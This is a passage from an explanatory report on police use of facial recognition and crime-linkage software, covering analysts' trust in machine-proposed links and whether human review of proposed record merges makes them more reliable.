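Old software partly caused the conflict over the threshold. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the tested version dates from 2020 and that the maker has updated it several times since.

The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes tests of it with the same set of photographs. Idemia's scores use a different scale, so its thresholds can't be compared with the old ones. The highest score for a wrong person was 3,051 and the lowest for a right person was 3,981. Any threshold between those numbers produced no missed matches and no false ones for any group.

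Differences between groups reappeared outside that range but were smaller than with the old software. At a setting where 2% of searches for absent people returned someone, the rate was 3.8% for Black women and 1.1% for white women, a difference that could have been chance. At a much higher setting, where the software found 95% of the people who were there, it found 90.2% of Black women and 95.3% of Black men, a statistically significant difference.

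The perfect score is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the software never makes mistakes. Even if all 3,914 searches were independent, a test with no false matches could not rule out a true false-match rate of 0.08%. Since the photographs came from only 401 people, a more cautious calculation puts the upper limit at about 0.75%. A database of 19 million faces would also contain more lookalikes, so some wrong matches would probably score above 3,051. The volunteers included one pair of identical twins, whose photographs scored as high against each other as two photographs of the same person normally do. The laboratory excluded that comparison from the results.

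The laboratory's report does not state which threshold the police will use. The Home Office planned to begin operational trials in early 2026 and promised to evaluate them.

### The 2026 inspection

The police inspectorate for England and Wales published its review of these searches in November 2026. It still found that the software was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, which suggests the old version remained in use for at least part of the inspection. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, reports that some investigators did not know the results were intelligence rather than evidence. Some did not look for enough other evidence before acting, and in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. Users also searched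 with images that were blurred or showed several faces.

These failings weaken the argument that human checks make up for a low threshold, although the inspectors' findings don't show how often the checks fail. Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the police chiefs, replied that forces remained committed to using it responsibly, and he welcomed the inspectors' recognition of its "exciting possibilities".

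The inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026). The article is a second-hand account from a company that sells face comparison software. If the count is comparable with the council's, searches now return a possible match more often than before the 2024 change, when 56% did. Police may have lowered the threshold further, or the database and the search photographs may have changed. CaraComp does not say how many searches returned the right person.

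The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced new safeguards and an independent watchdog in the same month. If the watchdog made police forces publish their threshold and how many matches proved correct, outsiders could judge whether the forces were right to want the lower threshold back.

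## Do investigators and intelligence analysts trust machine-proposed links?

The police forces that wanted the lower face-search threshold back found its results useful, but that doesn't show how much the forces trusted those results. Researchers have studied trust more directly by interviewing police and intelligence staff, running experiments with them and, in one case, tracking analysts' eyes as they used software that links crimes. Most participants were willing to use a machine's suggestions but wanted to check them. The studies are small and provide almost no evidence on whether the suggestions deserved that much trust.

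### How LATIS ranks crimes

The Serious Crime Analysis Section, a unit of Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA), looks for sexual offences that the same stranger may have committed. The national database of these crimes holds about 37,000 cases. An analyst starts from one crime, the index offence, lists behaviours the offender might repeat, and searches for other crimes that share them. The behaviours also have to be distinctive, because one that most such offenders share doesn't help the analyst tell them apart.

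LATIS automates the first search. It ranks other crimes by the probability that they share an offender with the index offence, according to *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (July 2026). Beside each probability are a bar and five coloured cells, one for each feature the model uses: similarity of method, distance, the time between the crimes, the difference in time of day, and the difference in the victims' ages. A stronger colour means the feature contributed more to the score, so an analyst can see whether a crime ranks highly because it happened nearby or because the method was similar.

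A second chart, a radar plot, compares these features across a few selected crimes. The third display, the behavioural matrix, opens in its own window. It automatically fills in the kind of crime-comparison spreadsheet that analysts traditionally build by hand, sometimes with more than a hundred columns. A coloured cell marks a behaviour that the offender showed.

Analysts can use the matrix to check the model's ranking because the matrix does not use the model's score. The check is only partly independent, however, because analysts fill the matrix with crimes that the model has already picked out, and the matrix and the model probably use the same coded records. If someone coded an offence wrongly, the score and the matrix could both be wrong, and the analyst would have to check another source to find out.

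### Six analysts and 16 sessions

Three analysts and three senior analysts volunteered to try LATIS on real crime series they did not already know. Four of them worked through three series and two worked through two, for a total of 16 sessions. Most sessions lasted between 75 and 120 minutes. An eye-tracker recorded where the analysts looked on the screen, the software logged each time they opened the matrix, and two researchers took notes. The screen showed only the 20 highest-ranked crimes. At least one of these belonged to the same series as the index offence, but neither the analysts nor the researchers in the room knew that.

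The analysts opened the matrix at least ten times in 12 of the 16 sessions. In 260 of the 279 openings they compared the index offence with one other crime, so they seem to have checked candidates one by one. On the main screen they looked most often at the case reference number, which they needed to find the crime in other databases, followed by similarity of method and distance. The researchers call this partial trust, because the analysts used the ranking to decide what to read and then turned to evidence they already knew how to judge.

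The analysts differed widely in how often they opened the matrix. One analyst accounts for three of the four sessions with fewer than ten openings, and opened it only once in each of the second and third series, for 19 seconds and then 11. This analyst may have trusted the model more, been less interested in the matrix or preferred another database, since the eye-tracker did not record anything off the screen. Another analyst had the matrix open for 129 minutes in one session, longer than most sessions lasted, so the time it was open is a poor guide to how long anyone spent reading it.

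The average opening lasted 2.5 minutes in the first series, 1.7 in the second and 1.6 in the third. The researchers attribute the fall to the complexity of the first index offence and to growing familiarity with the tool. The analysts may also have been starting to take the ranking for granted. But the decline may not be steady. Two people missed the third series, and among the four who completed all three, the average fell from 2.2 minutes to 1.2 and then rose to 1.6.

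Partway down the list, the analysts stopped looking at the probabilities but kept looking at method and distance. This may be a sensible use of time, because crimes lower on the list are less likely to share an offender, but it also makes it easy to miss a true link with a low score. The study does not report where the true links were on the lists or whether anyone found them. The team had chosen series with known links, so it could have counted right and wrong decisions, but it measured only how people used the tool. Because every list contained a true link, the sessions also could not show what analysts do when all the software's best suggestions are wrong.

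The software's radar plot showed incorrect data, and participants pointed this out to the researchers, who dropped the chart from their results. The study does not report how many participants noticed the error or how long it took them. The error also complicates the finding of partial trust. Analysts who saw that one part of the screen was wrong had good reason to check the rest, so they may have opened the matrix more often than they would have with a working tool.

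After each session, the analysts answered questions about usefulness, ease of use and satisfaction. They rated LATIS highest on ease of use and ease of learning, but disagreed about whether it made them more productive. Ratings rose from one session to the next, although the tool stayed the same. The questionnaires covered usability, so "partial trust" is the researchers' interpretation of the analysts' behavior.

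Behaviour can be a misleading guide to trust. In *Analytic Behavior and Trust Building in Visual Analytics*, Sacha, Boesecke and colleagues (2016) asked nine students to test claims about football matches with an analysis program and to rate their trust in each finding. Two students did less work on findings they trusted more, but the group as a whole showed no clear relationship between trust and effort. The sample was small, and analysing football matches is very different from analysing sexual offences. Still, an analyst might open the matrix because the score looks doubtful or because a supervisor will ask to see the comparison, so opening it does not necessarily show distrust.

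The LATIS sessions are the best direct evidence of how police analysts use machine-proposed links, but they cannot show how common this behaviour is. All six participants came from one unit, and volunteers may like new software more than their colleagues do. The team that developed LATIS also ran the evaluation, which the NCA partly funded.

### CrimeLink Explorer in Tucson

Almost twenty years earlier, police in Tucson, Arizona, had tested CrimeLink Explorer, a program that proposed links between people. It searched 239,780 incident reports for chains of associates connecting named individuals. The department's existing program, COPLINK Detect, could find only direct associates, so an investigator had to follow each name in turn. If everyone has seven associates, a search four steps deep produces 2,401 connections to consider. One person in the Tucson data had 107 direct associates.

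CrimeLink Explorer could score links in two ways. The first used co-occurrence in the incident reports. The second used rules drawn mainly from interviews with ten of the department's analysts and officers, who estimated how often different kinds of evidence pointed to a strong relationship:

| Evidence | Probability of a strong relationship |
|---|---|
| Both people arrested for the same crime | 99% |
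| Suspect and victim in a homicide | 97% |
| Shared address or phone number | 15% |
| Suspect and victim in a bank robbery | 1% |

Shared addresses and phone numbers scored low because police records contain typing errors and suspects give false details. Under that rule alone, Samuel Steele and his son, who share a mobile number, would probably not count as having a strong relationship.

To score a chain, the program multiplied the probabilities of its links. A link at 0.99 followed by one at 0.97 gives 0.96, while three links at 0.5 give only 0.125. Standard route-finding methods look for the smallest total distance, so the designers converted each probability *w* into a distance:

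d = −ln(w)

Adding these distances has the same effect as multiplying the probabilities, so the shortest route is the most probable chain of links. Multiplying assumes that the links are independent, which is doubtful in a family or a gang.

The published summary of the test lists ten investigators, but the detailed results cover 13, nine of whom did the tasks twice. In each of the 22 rounds, an investigator had up to 30 minutes to look for the strongest chains between three people using COPLINK Detect. The investigator also used CrimeLink Explorer to search for chains between three other people, trying each scoring method in turn, and rated, from 1 to 7, their agreement with each link's score.

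The older program took nearly 24 minutes on average, and investigators failed to finish in 10 of the 22 rounds. CrimeLink Explorer took 37 seconds. Investigators gave the rule-based scores an average agreement rating of 4.83, compared with 2.86 for the co-occurrence scores. They also thought the rules would be more useful for finding leads.

The time saved is convincing, although it covers only finding a chain, not checking whether the people on it know each other. The agreement ratings are much weaker evidence. The researchers called them a measure of accuracy, but nobody compared the scores with independent evidence about the relationships. Both methods had found the same chains, so the investigators were judging only the numbers attached to them, and they preferred the numbers based on their own colleagues' beliefs. Those beliefs may have been right, but a department will tend to agree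 with a program that repeats its own views, even when they are mistaken.

### Advice that matches an officer's own view

*Just like I thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested the effect of agreement in an experiment with 124 Dutch police officers. Each officer read up to three scenarios, involving a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each one, a mock AI system predicted where the offenders would flee and recommended one of two places to intercept them. The recommended place was sometimes the one police would normally expect, such as a road near the motorway after a cash machine robbery, and sometimes the other. Only some recommendations came with a short reason.

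The officers rated their trust in the advice from 1 to 7:

| | No reason given | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Advice against usual police judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Advice in line with usual police judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted advice about 0.4 of a point more when it matched police judgement, a statistically significant difference. Giving a reason for the advice did not significantly change their trust. The odds of officers following the advice rose by about 28% for each extra point of trust, but that result only just reached statistical significance.

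Officers in Selten and colleagues' experiment trusted advice modestly more when it agreed with what they already thought, but their trust was fairly high either way. Even unexpected advice without a reason scored well above the middle of the scale, so the researchers overstate the result when they conclude that officers trust only advice that confirms their own view. The researchers also suggest that officers' independence could help them correct faulty recommendations. The experiment can't show this because neither location was set as the right answer, so an officer who overruled the system could have been rejecting good advice.

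In the face-matching experiments, by contrast, wrong answers from a machine swayed people. The difference may be that officers have learned where robbers tend to flee, while a volunteer looking at two unfamiliar faces has little knowledge to check the computer's answer against. Volunteers who were sure of their first answer seldom changed it.

Both effects could occur in the same police unit. An analyst with no opinion about a proposed link may accept it because the software suggested it, while a colleague who already suspects Steele may accept it because it fits that suspicion. The colleague may also not look for contrary evidence. Most of the students who tested claims about football looked only for evidence that a claim was true, even after the researchers pointed this out.

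### Interviews with investigators and intelligence staff

For *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement* (2025), Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues interviewed 12 investigators at a British law enforcement agency about a system the researchers were developing. The agency did not allow recordings, so the published remarks come from the interviewers' notes and may not be the investigators' exact words. The crime type and the system's main functions are confidential. Several of the researchers later worked on the LATIS evaluation, so agreement between the two studies is not fully independent evidence. The investigators had not yet used the finished system at work, so the interviews are evidence of what they expected to need.

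American researchers asked intelligence staff about tools they had used. In *Trustable AI*, Dorton and Harper collected nine stories from naval intelligence, four about gaining trust in an AI system and five about losing it. *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work* (Dorton and Harper, 2022) reports the main findings of the wider study, and *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Dorton, 2022) uses its 30 incidents to examine how other people affect a user's trust. These stories concern real work, but people choose which incidents to tell and may remember a dramatic failure better than a year of ordinary use. Many of the tools also did jobs other than linking records.

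### Reasons and sources

Investigators in the British interviews wanted a short report explaining each result, with a confidence score beside it. One wanted to see why the system had given each score, and another preferred a tool that showed when a result was uncertain. Nowack and colleagues argue that low scores can build trust as well as high ones, because users can see from them when to look for more evidence, but this works only if the scores are calibrated.

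Understanding the tool was also the most common theme in the naval stories, appearing in eight of the nine, including all five about lost trust. In the wider study, explainability and performance were the most prominent factors, though most incidents involved at least two factors.

These accounts seem to conflict with the Dutch experiment, in which giving reasons had no significant effect. But the officers in that experiment received only a sentence or two about a single recommendation, such as that robbers often flee by motorway, which many of them would have known. The naval staff wanted to know how a system worked and when it was likely to fail. One signals intelligence collector learned that a system was good at drawing attention to signals but poor at identifying them, and used it only to draw attention to them. Understanding the system helped the collector decide when to rely on it,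 which is more useful than trusting it more.

Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025) argue in *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* that an explanation should ideally help an officer decide whether to follow, reject or cross-check a recommendation, and that how well it does so depends on the person and the task. LATIS gives analysts some of this help. Its coloured cells show which features raised a score, and analysts can use the case number to look up the source. For a proposed merge of the two Steeles, an equivalent explanation would show that the score depends mostly on a shared phone and give access to the custody and witness records it came from.

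### Familiar features

The LATIS analysts paid most attention to method and distance, both standard evidence in crime linkage. They were less interested in time of day and the other features that appear less often in published research. One analyst wanted to remove features that seemed irrelevant to a case, and three wanted to hide matrix behaviours that did not interest them.

Familiar evidence is easier to check, because an analyst knows how often it misleads. But if analysts accept only the links they would have made by hand, the model will save time without finding many new ones. This may be a small loss in LATIS, because method and distance also contribute most to its score. The loss would be greater in a program whose advantage came from a pattern analysts have never used.

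### Past errors

One investigator in the British interviews recalled an earlier tool that identified things correctly but also produced "a lot of false positives". Errors or false alarms appeared in three of the five naval stories about losing trust and in none of the stories about gaining it.

Dorton and Harper also describe a junior sailor on an aircraft carrier who reported a dangerous aircraft that could not have been there. The sailor did not know that the software was set to label anything it detected as the most dangerous possibility it couldn't rule out. The officer in charge of the ship's response nearly called the crew to battle stations, and afterwards lost trust in the sailor, the supervisor and their whole section. The section took almost half the deployment to regain that trust. A police analyst who passes on a false link because of an unfamiliar threshold could lose colleagues'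 trust in the same way.

A poor interface can make it hard to restore a user's lost trust. MITRE's *ELATE* (2024), guidance from an American research organisation, describes a user who spent hours a day combing through reports after an incident with an AI tool. Relevant information was hard to find, so the user used the tool less often and had fewer chances to see it work.

Analysts are right to be cautious after past errors, but they are more likely to notice a false link on the screen than a merge that the software missed or made without showing them. A unit that judges software by the mistakes it remembers will therefore tend to be hardest on programs that propose too many links, and may think well of one that misses links or merges records unseen.

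Staff in the wider American study also worried about errors in the data behind a tool. In seven cases, the way other people had entered or labelled data affected users' trust. One participant complained that the analysts labelling examples could not answer "I don't know" and "had to make a call". People who review record pairs face the same problem if they can only choose "match" or "non-match".

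### Control over the final decision

In workshops before the LATIS trial, analysts asked to remain responsible for the final decision. The investigators in the other British study also wanted a person to check results, and one wanted to be able to decide manually regardless of the system's output. Another was happy to spend time explaining why an output needed changing, which would also provide the written reasons that many products don't record.

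These studies show that investigators value control but not how much it raises their trust, because none compared people who had the final say with people who didn't. Control could reassure investigators without improving their decisions. In two of the American incidents, users lost trust because colleagues who depended on an AI system no longer had the expertise to spot its errors. Those colleagues could still overrule the system, but they didn't know when they should.

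In four other incidents, outside information confirmed or contradicted the system and changed the user's trust in it. Confirmation is a good reason for trust only if the source is independent.

In ten incidents, users' trust depended on whether people who did the work had helped to design the tool. According to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, recommends that organisations understand analysts' real working conditions before introducing machine learning, because those conditions affect how analysts handle its output. The foreword to another of the institute's reports, CETaS's *AI and Strategic Decision Making* (2024), argues that questions of bias, robustness and source validation apply to AI as much as to traditional sources. On that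 view, an analyst would question a merged record as they would an informant's tip, asking, for example, where it came from and whether anyone else had checked it.

Design can also raise trust without making a system more accurate. A user quoted by MITRE said a sleek, organised screen mattered more for trust than the algorithm did. Two of the British investigators named ease of use among a system's most important qualities. Better design helps when it makes evidence easier to find, but a false merge looks as convincing as a correct one on a tidy screen.

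### Trust and the threshold for merging

None of these studies varied the threshold for automatic merging and measured the effect on analysts' trust. LATIS and CrimeLink Explorer both propose links without merging records. The change to face searches of the Police National Database came closest to such an experiment, but the forces' complaints about empty results are not a measure of trust.

The effect could be large, because the threshold determines which of the software's decisions analysts see. Suppose a program automatically merges pairs that score above 0.95 and sends 1,000 less certain pairs to analysts, who find that 700 are true matches. The force then raises the threshold to 0.99, which adds 2,000 pairs to the queue, 1,940 of them true matches. Analysts now see 3,000 pairs, of which 88% are true matches, up from 70%.

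The analysts' opinion of the software would probably improve, although its scoring had not changed. They might also check each pair less carefully, at a time when the queue had gained 60 false matches with very high scores. If the force lowered the threshold again, the software would merge those 60 pairs without showing them to anyone. The analysts would see mostly doubtful pairs and might decide that the software had got worse.

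## Does human correction make the links more reliable?

Review makes links more reliable if the final set is more accurate than either the software or people would have produced alone, by enough to justify the time. The comparison with the software is complicated because, working alone, it could either merge a doubtful pair of records or keep them separate. Analysts' opinions of the software don't measure reliability, since they can change without any change in the links that remain after review.

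### One thousand doubtful pairs

Suppose the software sends analysts 1,000 proposed merges from the review band, and 600 are correct. A careful reviewer accepts 95% of the correct merges and 20% of the wrong ones, while a hasty reviewer accepts 99% and 80%, respectively.

| | Merges made | Right | Wrong | True matches lost | Share of merges that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge everything | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 0 | 60% |
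| Hasty reviewer | 914 | 594 | 320 | 6 | 65% |
| Careful reviewer | 650 | 570 | 80 | 30 | 88% |
| Leave everything apart | 0 | 0 | 0 | 600 | – |

The hasty reviewer does little better than no reviewer. At five minutes a pair, the force would spend 83 hours checking and still make 320 false merges. A manager who saw only the 91% acceptance rate might think the software was excellent.

The careful reviewer prevents 320 false merges but also rejects 30 true ones, a clear improvement on merging everything. Compared with leaving every pair apart, the careful reviewer adds 570 true merges and 80 false ones, which is worthwhile only if a false merge is less than about seven times as bad as a missed one (570 ÷ 80). At the ratio of 50 used earlier to set a threshold, the careful reviewer's mistakes are as bad as 80 × 50 + 30 = 4,030 missed merges, while leaving every pair apart misses only 600.

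A force could do better by ignoring even a careful reviewer, because the reviewer's approval may not make a match likely enough to meet the threshold for merging. At a ratio of 50, the force should merge only pairs that are at least 98% likely to match, and this reviewer's approval raises the probability only to 88%. To reach 98% while accepting 95% of the right pairs, the reviewer could accept no more than 11 of the 400 wrong ones, or under 3%. Howard's volunteers accepted 19% of difficult non-matching faces without prompting from a computer.

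Requiring two careful reviewers to agree would raise the share of correct merges to 97%, and requiring three would raise it to 99%, but only if their mistakes were independent. The force could also treat a reviewer's approval as a lead instead of merging the records, so each mistake would do less harm.

Reviewing proposed merges does not affect the merges made automatically. If the software has automatically merged another 9,000 pairs and 98% are right, 180 are false, more than twice as many as the careful reviewer let through.

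### When people and AI do better together

Research on other tasks gives some idea of when review is likely to help. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers compared experiments with different scales using Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average results by their standard deviation. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

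People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). When the task was to choose between fixed options, as a reviewer does, the loss was slightly larger (g = −0.27).

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe used the same design for several tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine.

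If the same holds for records, a force should have people review the pairs on which they are better than the software. They probably aren't better on clean records with full names and birth dates, where the old study Winkler cites found that a computer often did better without clerks. They can help more when a record is incomplete and they can open the original statement or telephone another force. The review band is a crude way to find such pairs, since it contains pairs that are hard for the software. But some pairs may be hard because the records contain too little information, and a person who sees only the same fields will find those hard too.

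The review band also divides the work between people and software, but few of the early experiments tested anything similar. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, and only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task. Those three showed a small average gain that could have been due to chance.

The same researchers have since built a version that AI agents update as new studies appear. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers as of 26 October 2026. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most studies never tested the AI by itself. A police force that only compared analysts with and without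 software would also lack a test of the software alone, and might keep a reviewer who was making the software's results worse.

In the update, dividing the work was associated with better results. Explanations were too, at least compared with people working alone, although the 2024 analysis found no significant effect from showing explanations or the AI's confidence. These comparisons are exploratory, since experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The update leaves out rule-based aids and simple predictive models, so it is more relevant to a language model that matches records than to a program like Splink. Results in both analyses varied widely between experiments, so the averages can't predict what would happen in a particular police unit.

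### Choosing which pairs people see

A force can also improve review by choosing more carefully which pairs to check. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, calculate the best upper and lower thresholds for a given amount of review. If a false match and a missed match are equally bad, checking a pair with match probability p prevents an expected loss equal to the smaller of p and 1 − p. The best pairs to check are therefore those with p closest to 0.5.

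That changes if a false merge is 50 times as bad as a missed one. The expected loss that a perfect reviewer prevents is then the smaller of p and 50 × (1 − p), which is highest when p is about 0.98. Reviewing a pair at 0.98 prevents nearly twice as much expected loss as reviewing one at 0.5. Even reviewing a pair at 0.991, the inflated score the two Steeles received because of their shared phone, prevents almost as much as reviewing one at 0.5. A force that fears false merges should therefore have people check many pairs that look almost certain to match.

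Muric and Minton applied their method to scores from their own company's entity resolution system. They estimated an F1 above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of pairs going to review, and close to 0.99 with just under 5%. Further review added little to the estimate. They had no correct answers for these pairs, so they calculated the F1 from the scores themselves, assuming that the scores were calibrated and that reviewers never made mistakes.

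Match probabilities can be badly calibrated. In the Splink test by Lam and colleagues, one band of 53,107 pairs had an average match probability of 0.02, yet 71% of those pairs were true matches. Bands that averaged 0.02 or less contained about a quarter of all the true matches. A force that automatically rejected every pair below 0.05 would discard most of those matches without a reviewer seeing them.

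Lam and colleagues instead sample pairs from every score band. To find the ambiguous records that deserve extra attention, they use perplexity, which is roughly the number of candidates still in contention:

perplexity = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability that candidate i is the right one, assuming one of them is. If two Samuel Steeles are equally likely, the perplexity is 2. If one has a probability of 0.98 and the other 0.02, it is about 1.1. A small group of 293 records had an average perplexity of 77, so a reviewer shown only one candidate for such a record would get a very misleading view of it.

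*Improving Machine-based Entity Resolution with Limited Human Effort* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to predict where the software is wrong. The method starts with the program's estimate for each pair and adjusts it using pairs that people have already labelled and that contain some of the same words. It then ranks pairs by their risk of error, based on the worst 20% of outcomes that fit the evidence. In tests on 41,416 pairs of research papers and 20,314 pairs of products, this ranking found more mistakes for the same number of checks than sending people the pairs the program was least sure about. The advantage shrank as the remaining mistakes became rarer.

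*r-HUMO* (Hou, Chen and colleagues, 2018), a related method, shows how much work a demanding standard can take. It required at least 95% of the final matches to be right and at least 95% of the true matches to be found. The last two columns of the table follow from its results.

| Data | Pairs | True matches | Share reviewed | Pairs reviewed | Reviews per true match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 100,077 | 5,267 | 6.7% | 6,700 | 1.3 |
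| Products | 313,040 | 1,085 | 15.9% | 49,600 | 46 |
| Songs | 289,893 | 13,756 | 35.4% | 102,600 | 7.5 |

Lowering the target to 90% would have nearly halved the work on products. The experiment took the correct answer to each check from the data, so no person did any of this work.

That matters most where true matches are rare. If real reviewers checked the 49,600 product pairs and wrongly accepted just 1% of the non-matches, they would add about 485 false matches to at most 1,085 true ones. No more than 69% of the matches would then be right, instead of the promised 95%. Most of those non-matches are probably easy to reject, but a tired reviewer could still wrongly accept one in a hundred. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the final result can be no better than the reviewers' work. The assumption of a perfect reviewer remains common. *ALER* (2026), a newer system for choosing which pairs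 to label, also makes it.

Even a well-chosen queue of doubtful pairs misses errors that the software makes with confidence. *PairAudit* (Tao and Jiang, 2026) addresses this problem in software that detects attacks on computer networks. The method proposes replacing up to a third of the review queue with cases that look normal by themselves but fit oddly with their neighbours. Reviewers first check some of the proposed replacements and some of the cases they would displace, and the full exchange goes ahead only if the replacements contain more mistakes. On average, this corrected more errors than reviewing the least certain cases, with the same total number of checks.

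Merged records might benefit from a similar approach. If a merged record shows Steele in custody in one county while he was giving a witness statement in another, it would deserve a check, however high its match score. The gains seen with network attacks may not carry over, but this is at least a way to look for the mistakes that a review band hides.

### A system that people used for five years

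*Detective Gadget* (Buoncristiano, Mecca and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that repeats the matching after each round of human corrections. It joins records with identical identifying details, such as a journal's title, and then flags groups that look suspicious. A person confirms each flagged match or corrects the data that caused it. The program then looks for similar records it may have missed, has the person check those, and reuses all the person's decisions when it runs again.

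On six sets of data, including restaurants, events and research papers, the program's final F1 ranged from 0.861 to 1.000. It beat the five other programs tested on every set, though sometimes narrowly, as with 0.863 against 0.848 for music CDs. On four of the six sets, it was already ahead after the first round, before anyone had answered a question, so people's corrections can't explain the whole lead. In later rounds, it mainly found matches it had missed, while the share of its matches that were correct barely changed. Buoncristiano and colleagues do not report how often the people answering made mistakes.

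They also used the program to match academic journals for an Italian research evaluation system. In the first version, covering 42,756 records, users answered 5,107 questions about possible matches in 6,750 seconds, or about 1.3 seconds each. Writing corrections and checking suspicious groups took roughly another three and a half hours. More than 50 institutions relied on the results over five years, and users reported only three errors.

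This is the best evidence here from real use, but there may have been more errors than the three reported, because nobody had a full list of correct matches to compare with the results. Academics can see the results and have a reason to notice if the system confuses their journal with another one, whereas a witness usually can't see that his police record contains another man's warrant. Spending 1.3 seconds on each answer may also be adequate for journal titles, most of which plainly differ, but not for a father and son with the same name.

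### What the software learns from corrections

If the software learns from a reviewer's correction to one pair of records, that correction may improve thousands of later decisions or, if it is wrong, spread the mistake to them.

Suppose the careful reviewer's 80 wrong acceptances all involve relatives who share a name and phone but have different dates of birth. The software uses the 650 accepted pairs to estimate how often dates of birth agree in true matches. The correct figure is 95%, but the software's estimate is 83%, because only 570 of the pairs are true matches and (570 × 0.95) ÷ 650 = 0.83. A disagreement on date of birth would then divide the odds of a match by 6 instead of 20. Because of the first reviewer's errors, the next reviewer would see a score of about 0.26 for the father and son whose true match probability was about 0.10, even if nothing else in the model changed.

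Random mistakes by reviewers do less damage than mistakes that many reviewers share, because they don't all shift the same weight in the same direction. If many reviewers make the same mistake, such as trusting a matching phone number, adding more reviewers only increases the confidence the software assigns to it.

The hasty reviewer causes a different problem. This reviewer follows the match score, so the answers would appear to confirm the software's scores. They suggest that 91% of pairs in the review band are matches, when only 60% are. Software that recalibrated on those answers would raise its scores and could start automatically merging pairs that it used to send for review.

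Accurate corrections can still help a great deal, especially at the start, when the software has few examples, but the benefit tends to fade. Chen and colleagues found that after the first rounds, having people fix the riskiest pairs improved the final results more than retraining the program on their answers. When Buoncristiano and colleagues tested a rival program, Dedupe, giving it more than 1,500 training examples sometimes made it less accurate. Neither study measured whether reviewers' mistakes contributed.

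Reviewers mostly see pairs the program was unsure about. A program trained only on these pairs learns a distorted picture of ordinary matches and learns nothing about the mistakes it made with high confidence. Lam and colleagues instead recommend choosing training pairs that cover many patterns of agreement and many kinds of people.

Storing decisions is safer than retraining in one respect, because each answer applies only to the records or values it concerned. It also saves work. Four successive updates to the Italian journal data in 2019 required no new answers. But a stored mistake would also be reapplied with each update, and nobody would be asked to reconsider it.

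Checking the reviewers can keep bad answers out of the training data. *Auto-Features* (2026), a project that linked phrases in car advertisements to standard features, compared answers from 44 annotator accounts with a language model's. Two accounts had linked unrelated items, such as "Alarm" to a power socket and a leather steering wheel. The researchers checked all 30 affected records by hand, confirmed that the annotators had misread the task, and substituted the model's answers.

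The manual check was essential. If a project removed every analyst who disagreed with the model, agreement would rise without making the people or the model more accurate, and the project might lose the one analyst who had noticed a real fault.

In the system that Pavani and colleagues built, a language model, rather than a person, labels pairs by following a written procedure, and those labels train a cheaper matching program. *Adaptive Graph Refinement and Label Propagation with LLMs for Cost-Effective Entity Resolution* (2026) describes language models as a "pseudo-crowd" that can replace paid workers, whose work needs repeated checks because they make errors. A model's labels need checking too, particularly if it makes the same error every time.

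### What a police field test would measure

None of the studies of police and intelligence software described here compared the accuracy of the final links with and without human review. *Linking Graph Entities with Multiplicity and Provenance* (Liu, Kwashie and colleagues, 2019) describes Certus, a program that marks whether a user has confirmed each proposed match, because in policing "we want 100% precision". But the paper's experiments measured only how quickly databases could update the matches.

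A force could measure this by testing analysts on custody records with the fingerprints hidden, as suggested earlier. It would need perhaps 1,000 pairs of records, 600 in which both records belong to the same person and 400 in which they belong to different people. Staff would mix the pairs into analysts' ordinary work, using copies so that a wrong answer could not change a live record.

The force would need a third group of reviewers who never see the match score, in addition to the two groups already proposed, which see it either from the start or only after answering. It would assign pairs to the groups at random and record what the software would have done with each pair at its current thresholds. The force could then compare the software alone, reviewers without the score, and reviewers who see the score before or after answering, along with the minutes spent on each pair.

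*MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) shows that planted errors can expose weak reviewers. The researchers added false errors to lists of translation errors, then had people check the lists. The typical reviewer left 8.8% of the false errors unchanged for Chinese to English and 13.5% for English to German, but one reviewer left 78.8% unchanged, which a team average could have obscured.

A force can't plant enough pairs to represent every kind of record, so it should also have a second analyst review a random sample of real decisions without seeing the first answer or the score. The sample has to include automatic merges and rejections, which the original analysts never saw.

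*Better Retrieval, Limited Clustering Gains* (2026) gives a small example of such an audit. One reviewer, with help from AI, judged 137 pairs of company records and noted a reason and a source for each. At first, the reviewer saw names, countries and random identifiers, but not the program's answers. The reviewer reached a decision on 136 pairs, and all 136 decisions matched the existing labels. But for 107 of the 137 pairs, the only source was the international register of company identifiers. Perfect agreement means less when the evidence may not be independent, so a police auditor should check the original statements and custody files as well as the database entries made from them.

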